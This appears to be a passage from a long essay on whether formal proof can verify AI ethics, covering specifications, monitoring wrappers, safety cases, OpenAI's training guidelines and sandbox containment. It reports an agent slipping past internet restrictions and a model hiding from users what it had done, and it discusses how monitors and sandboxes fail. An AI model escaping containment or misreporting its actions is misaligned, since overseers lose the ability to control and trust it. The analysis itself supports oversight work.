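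Other practitioners agree that the difficulty now lies in specifying what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a verification firm in *The proof is in the spec*, say the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Succinct found it harder to write the definitions and statements that people have to trust than to get the proofs. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and the assumptions around them as proof search grows. Part of the programme's tooling work is meant to help people audit both by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

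Even in mathematics, where statements are unusually clear, somebody has to check that the formal version matches what was meant. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released in November 2026 consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the organisations that examined it as certifying "both the statement and the proof". A perfect proof of a slightly different statement would not have settled the hypothesis. Mathematicians could compare the Lean statement with a conjecture that dates from 1859, but a developer who formalises "do not manipulate the user" has no agreed statement to compare it with.

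Assumptions need the same attention. A post on kirancodes.me describes fuzzing a compression library proved correct in Lean. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the library's own code. The runs did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, and one was in the supporting code that Lean programs run on. This is strong evidence that the proofs worked, and also a good reason to keep testing.

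How much time a project saves therefore depends on what share of the work was proof. Suppose that proving takes 15 months, and writing and auditing the specification takes one. Instant proofs would cut the project from 16 months to one. If the specification takes 15 months and the proof one, they would save about 6%. A rule against crashing is close to the first case, because the same short specification works for hundreds of programs. Most ethical requirements are closer to the second. Dennis and Fisher's early checks took seconds, but which properties to check is still an open question.

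Better specification languages will help with part of this. Ammann wants to express limits such as a maximum probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Such a limit would let the low-fuel aircraft land, but it would permit both the road and the riskier field, so the aircraft would still need its ranking. Ammann's thesis treats the choice of acceptable risks as a social question, and the programme has sought proposals on how groups could deliberate about those risks and combine their preferences.

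### The software around a model and the model's choices

Almost all of this evidence concerns ordinary software. Anthropic and Theorem verified conventional libraries, such as decompression programs and image decoders. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case closer to AI. The head of Anthropic's Claude Code team had a model formalise the company's toolkit for building agents, and this produced 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but note that it doesn't prove the code correct. The toolkit is also the software around the model, so correcting it doesn't change the model's judgement.

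Such work can still make a wrapper safer. For example, the email monitor has to open attachments, and an attacker could design a file that exploits a memory error to take control of the monitor. A proof like those in the October study would prevent that attack. *Agenra* also assumes, without proof, that an agent can't alter the monitor or its rules, and verified isolation could support that assumption. Neither proof would help determine whether the agent should advise a pensioner to take out a loan.

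FlashProve, another prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, deals more directly with the model itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it produces a cryptographic proof that one specific model generated one specific reply. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as the largest network in the verification competition. It can handle a model this large because each proof covers a single run, whereas the competition's tools have to cover every input in a set. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds, but producing proofs takes roughly 72 times as much computing per processor as running the model normally.

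This could be useful to an outside evaluator, who currently can't confirm that the model a company serves is the one that passed the tests. But the proof would be equally valid whether the model's reply was kind or cruel. People also still have to compare the formal statements with the published protocol and the running code, because Anthropic doesn't promise that all three match.

Proofs about a learned system's decisions are possible where someone can define the goal mathematically. Ammann hopes to have AI systems search for certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that establish a property of a system. One kind assigns a number to every state of a system, such as a power grid controlled by a neural network. If the number always falls until the grid returns to its normal state, the grid must recover from a disturbance. Nobody has to understand the network to rely on such a certificate.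 Doing the same for an ethical choice would require, for example, a number that measures how manipulative a conversation is becoming, and easier proof search doesn't provide one.

The programme also depends on alignment work done elsewhere. Ammann writes that AI agents should be able to help with proofs without being trusted blindly, but that how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. One of the thesis's open questions is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker will reject a bad proof from a hostile model, but if the same model drafted the specification, only people who audit the specification can notice a rule that leaves out the harm they care about.

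## How have researchers in machine ethics and in AI alignment judged its prospects?

As early as 2017, members of the tradition wrote that symbolic ethics suits limited domains, where designers can predict which decisions will come up. People who work on frontier AI have since become more interested in formal proof, often to secure the software and computers around a model. This interest doesn't imply support for verified ethics, since an engineer might want a proof that nobody can copy a model's weights and still think it hopeless to rank ethical principles.

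### What the machine ethicists conceded

After a week of discussions at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues set out the advantages and drawbacks of symbolic ethics in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017). The group of nine philosophers and engineers also included Fisher, Slavkovik, Winfield and Roman Yampolskiy, who later wrote *On Controllability of AI*.

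With symbolic methods, designers choose an ethical theory before they build the system, and the theory stays the same afterwards. This gives them time to debate the choice and verify the result. They can also let customers adjust the system within limits. For example, the owner of a care robot might choose how often it gives reminders, and the designers could check that no setting stops it from calling an ambulance.

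Charisi and colleagues acknowledged that an ethical algorithm has to specify every scenario and context in which a decision can arise. It also has to give each abstract term a single, reduced interpretation, because nobody can write down everything that a word such as "harm" means in practice. Programmers have to encode common sense in a formal language too, and reasoning in a more expressive language takes more computation. Charisi and colleagues found it unsurprising that the latest breakthroughs in AI had come from statistical methods.

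Language models have since greatly reduced the problem of common sense. Charisi and colleagues mention "Cake or Death", a puzzle from the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. A person would know immediately, but a symbolic program can't choose until a programmer gives it a rule. A current language model would choose the cake without such a rule because it has learned from a huge amount of human writing.

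That weakens the case for writing all of a machine's ethics by hand, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that researchers in the tradition wanted. Dennis and Slavkovik open their 2018 survey with Mark Twain's remark that people know right from wrong but are morally inferior to any creature that can't do wrong. They wanted a machine that knows what is right and can't do anything else. A frontier model can explain why deception is wrong and still deceive someone. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a newspaper report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done.

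Charisi and colleagues also doubted that using a learning system avoids the choice of an ethical theory. Its designers still decide which features of a situation it uses. If they give it data about the consequences of actions but not about motives, they have largely chosen a theory already. Similarly, people who compare two answers from a language model see what it wrote but not why, so they may reward a flattering answer and a sincere one equally.

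A learned ethical rule can at least be readable. Dennis and Slavkovik describe GenEth, a program by Michael and Susan Anderson that learns from professional ethicists. Each training case is a pair of actions, one more ethical than the other, with scores for features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. The program works out a general principle from the differences, and it can explain a decision by stating the principle and how the two actions scored. Developers of language models also train on comparisons between pairs, but the resulting model of people's preferences is another large network, which nobody can read in this way. GenEth's clarity depends on the scores, and someone has to decide how much harm an action involves before the principle can apply to it.

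### Early plans for mixed systems

Charisi and colleagues thought learned systems were probably unsuitable for critical uses because they are black boxes, even if only the low-level parts use learning. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any robot that recognises objects with a neural network, and any wrapper around a language model. This standard is too strict, and it fits badly with their own expectation that most real systems would contain learned parts. Their suggestions for combining the two approaches are more useful, although they knew of no working ethical system that did so at the time.

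| Suggestion from 2017 | A possible version with a language model |
| --- | --- |
| A written policy for decisions that could kill someone, and learned preferences for matters such as the owner's autonomy | Fixed rules for emergencies, while the model judges how much advice a user wants |
| Learned methods by default, and written rules in listed contexts | The model converses freely, but a verified program checks every payment |
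| A learned component recognises an action's ethical implications, and a written theory chooses the action | A classifier labels the model's proposed actions, and a ranking like the aircraft's picks one |

The idea of written rules for listed contexts is still useful, because wrappers such as LeanGuard work in roughly this way. Dividing decisions by principle is difficult because a conversation about a medicine can change from a question of autonomy to one of life and death within one message, and the system has to detect the change. If a ranking relies on a classifier, it can fail when the classifier's labels are wrong.

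Dennis and Slavkovik's survey also explains why machine ethics had become urgent. Older AI systems each did one job, so developers could deal with ethical problems before release. By 2018 anyone could adapt off-the-shelf software, particularly machine learning, to tasks its developers hadn't foreseen. Explicit ethics is therefore most necessary in unpredictable settings. But a year earlier Charisi and colleagues, who included both Dennis and Slavkovik, had written that symbolic methods work best in predictable ones. This mismatch is a more serious problem for extending the approach to frontier models than the speed of any model checker.

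Dennis and Slavkovik were nevertheless fairly optimistic. They called the field young but saw researchers converging on similar designs and agreeing on the need for strong assurance. In most of the systems they surveyed, an ethical component sits on top of another system and receives already processed information. The researchers' agreement on this design is only weak evidence that it works, because they also shared the assumption that this information would be available.

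In 2024, Dennis and Fisher recommended testing systems that learn their ethics. Charisi and colleagues had already listed several forms that ethical requirements could take, including formal rules, example scenarios, and statistical limits on behaviour across a large set of test cases. OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec resemble the example scenarios and statistical limits. The tradition's advice on testing is therefore close to what frontier developers already do, so they would gain little from adopting it.

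### Proof as one part of a safety case

Charisi and colleagues compared the certification of a machine with the examinations people must pass before taking on a responsible job. They also noted that the safety of aircraft autopilots is usually measured by the number of accidents per mile flown. They doubted that this would be enough for other autonomous systems, partly because it leaves out how many people each accident hurts.

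In many safety-critical industries, engineers collect different types of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

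The unmanned aircraft shows how a proof would fit into a safety case. One claim might be that the agent never chooses a plan when it believes a more ethical one is available. The evidence would be the model checker's result, and the argument would be that the checker tried every combination of violated principles. The safety case would also need a claim that the aircraft can tell whether a field is empty, and the evidence for that would have to come from flight tests. If nobody had done those tests, a reviewer would see that the claim had no evidence, a gap that is much easier to miss when the theorem is presented on its own.

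Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence for AI safety cases, and formal methods are one of them. The others include experiments, expert judgement and data from real use. Traditional safety cases can rely heavily on deduction because engineers design an aircraft or a nuclear plant to a precise specification and understand how its parts behave. Lee and colleagues argue that this reasoning isn't enough for modern AI:

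- Developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it, and sometimes after release.
- Many tasks have no settled right answer, so evaluators can often show only that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces.
- A company that builds on another company's model may not control when that model changes.

The last problem affects some parts of a safety case much more than others. Suppose a bank uses another company's language model and has a verified monitor that blocks payments that lack a manager's approval. The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it still holds after the model changes. But if the bank also claims that the model gives customers sound advice, the tests behind that claim are then out of date. This is a practical reason to move a rule from the model into a verified component wherever the rule is precise enough.

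The top-level claims in a safety case can also be ethical principles such as fairness and transparency, as in work by Porter and others that Lee and colleagues cite. This approach has an aim close to that of machine ethics but requires less precision. A company could support a claim of fairness by comparing thousands of conversations and getting a review from experts, without writing a formula for fairness. But loosely worded principles can conflict without anyone noticing. Dennis and Fisher found the fault in their smart home only because the rules were precise enough for a program to search.

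### What OpenAI asks for before training continues

In September 2026, after several incidents with its own agents, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for every developer to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage at which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

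The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes technical guidelines for training, containment and monitoring. Formal proof could help with some of these much more than others.

| Guideline | Where a proof could help |
| --- | --- |
| Don't reward a model for cheating on its tasks | Only for cheats that someone can define exactly |
| Measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop above a threshold | The rule that stops the run, but not the measurement |
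| Strengthen the sandboxes that isolate agents, and have models attack them | Routes out of the sandbox that engineers have described |
| Keep agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them | The storage software |
| Catch nearly all misaligned actions with a live monitor | Very little, because "misaligned" has no exact definition |
| Page someone about an urgent alert, and pause the run automatically | The alert and pause software |

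The guidelines also recommend that several senior managers review the safety case and that each be able to veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers in charge of a run should answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

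This last rule is simple enough to write as a formula. Suppose the limit is ten minutes, and let F≤10 mean "within ten minutes". For every training run *r*:

G(alert(*r*) → F≤10 (acknowledged(*r*) ∨ paused(*r*)))

A model checker could easily verify alert software against this formula, but the formula would still be true if an engineer acknowledged an alert after nine minutes and then investigated for two hours while the run continued. OpenAI presumably expects whoever responds to pause the run if necessary, but the formula doesn't require it. A safer version would require the run to stay paused until someone had recorded a decision to resume.

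The rule about vetoes is ambiguous in a way that matters more. It could mean either of these:

- G(start(*r*) → ¬∃*m* Once vetoed(*m*, *r*))
- G(start(*r*) → ∀*m* Once approved(*m*, *r*))

Here *m* stands for any of the managers, and ∀*m* means "for every manager". If the chief scientist is on holiday and hasn't read the safety case, the run can start if it only needs an absence of vetoes, but has to wait if it needs everyone's approval. OpenAI may have settled internally which rule applies, but a company that adopts the guidelines from a summary could easily get it wrong.

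Model checking is particularly well suited to containment. An engineer can describe a network as a list of machines and permitted connections, and a checker can then search for any path from the sandbox to the internet. For example, a sandbox with no direct internet connection might still reach a cache of downloaded web pages that is itself connected to the internet. A search for paths would find this route, which a rule against direct connections would miss. OpenAI advises attacking every service that a model could touch during training, and gives an internet cache as an example. Such attacks are still necessary after a proof that no path exists, because an agent may find a route that the engineer's description leaves out. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

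Zvi wasn't sure that the guidelines would be enough, but thought that implementing them fully and honestly would be much better than current practice. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. It also said that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and that teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of the company's training systems.

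### What a proof adds to several layers of protection

OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that one failure needn't cause harm. As an example with invented figures, suppose a model has a 10% chance of trying to reach the internet during a run, the sandbox has a 5% chance of failing if it does, and the monitor has a 20% chance of missing an escape. If these chances are independent, the risk of an undetected escape is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.1%. A proof that removed half of the sandbox's failures would reduce this to 0.05%.

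But the chances may well not be independent. A model that can escape a good sandbox is probably better than average at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses 80% of successful escapes, the risk even with the improved sandbox is 0.2%, twice the original estimate. A proof about one layer is valuable, but someone still has to justify how the safety case combines the layers, and that justification usually depends on experiments.

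The importance of each layer also changes over time. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure that a model is aligned. Once the model is more widely used, its alignment and the controls on the surrounding system matter more. Proofs offer little help with the model's own judgement, so they help least with a layer that becomes more important as the model reaches the public. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

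Proof could also help outside reviewers. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check the completeness and consistency of AI safety cases. Under OpenAI's guidelines, managers at the company that wants to train the model hold the veto. An outsider who had the code, the specification and the proof could check the proof without trusting those managers, but would find it much harder to check a manager's opinion that a model seems well aligned.

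### Proof for the computers that run the model

A study by RAND, an American policy institute, aimed to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the systems on which AI runs, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres that could protect trained models from the most advanced state attackers. The design divides each centre into zones, uses devices that let data travel in only one direction, and relies on formally verified protocols for communication between zones.

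Ethical rules in a wrapper protect people only while the developer controls the model, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the monitor, the approval rules or the log. The secure data centre that RAND proposes, however, would protect a badly behaved model just as well as a good one. The proposal is therefore encouraging for formal methods, but it provides almost no evidence about whether engineers can verify ethical choices.

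Singh and Chawla have a broader aim in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They want to use formal methods to prove that trained models have desired safety properties, and to guide changes to a model during training. They argue that these methods give stronger grounds for trust than intuition, bug finding or benchmarks. Results from the neural network verification competition suggest that such proofs are still a long way off for frontier models. Singh and Chawla could also be right about formal methods in general even if nobody ever defines manipulation.

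### Direct influence and shared ancestry

The resemblance between wrappers, gatekeepers and ethical governors doesn't show that alignment researchers took the idea from machine ethics. Engineers were checking programs against formal rules at run time before the model-checking tradition in machine ethics began, and Charisi and colleagues treat these methods as established tools that machine ethics could adopt. OpenAI presents safety cases as a practice from other safety-critical industries. Dickson compares guaranteed safe AI with the calculations that structural engineers use to model forces on buildings and bridges. Researchers with similar problems could have arrived at similar designs from any of these starting points.

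Machine ethics researchers have borrowed some ideas from AI safety. Charisi and eight co-authors, including the AI safety researcher Yampolskiy, took the "Cake or Death" problem from Armstrong.

The clearest influence in the other direction is on Drechsler and Plump, who borrowed the ranking of principles, the part of the tradition that is hardest to find elsewhere in engineering. A network firewall designer can learn about model checking from many sources, but few of them explain how a program should choose between telling the truth and protecting a life.
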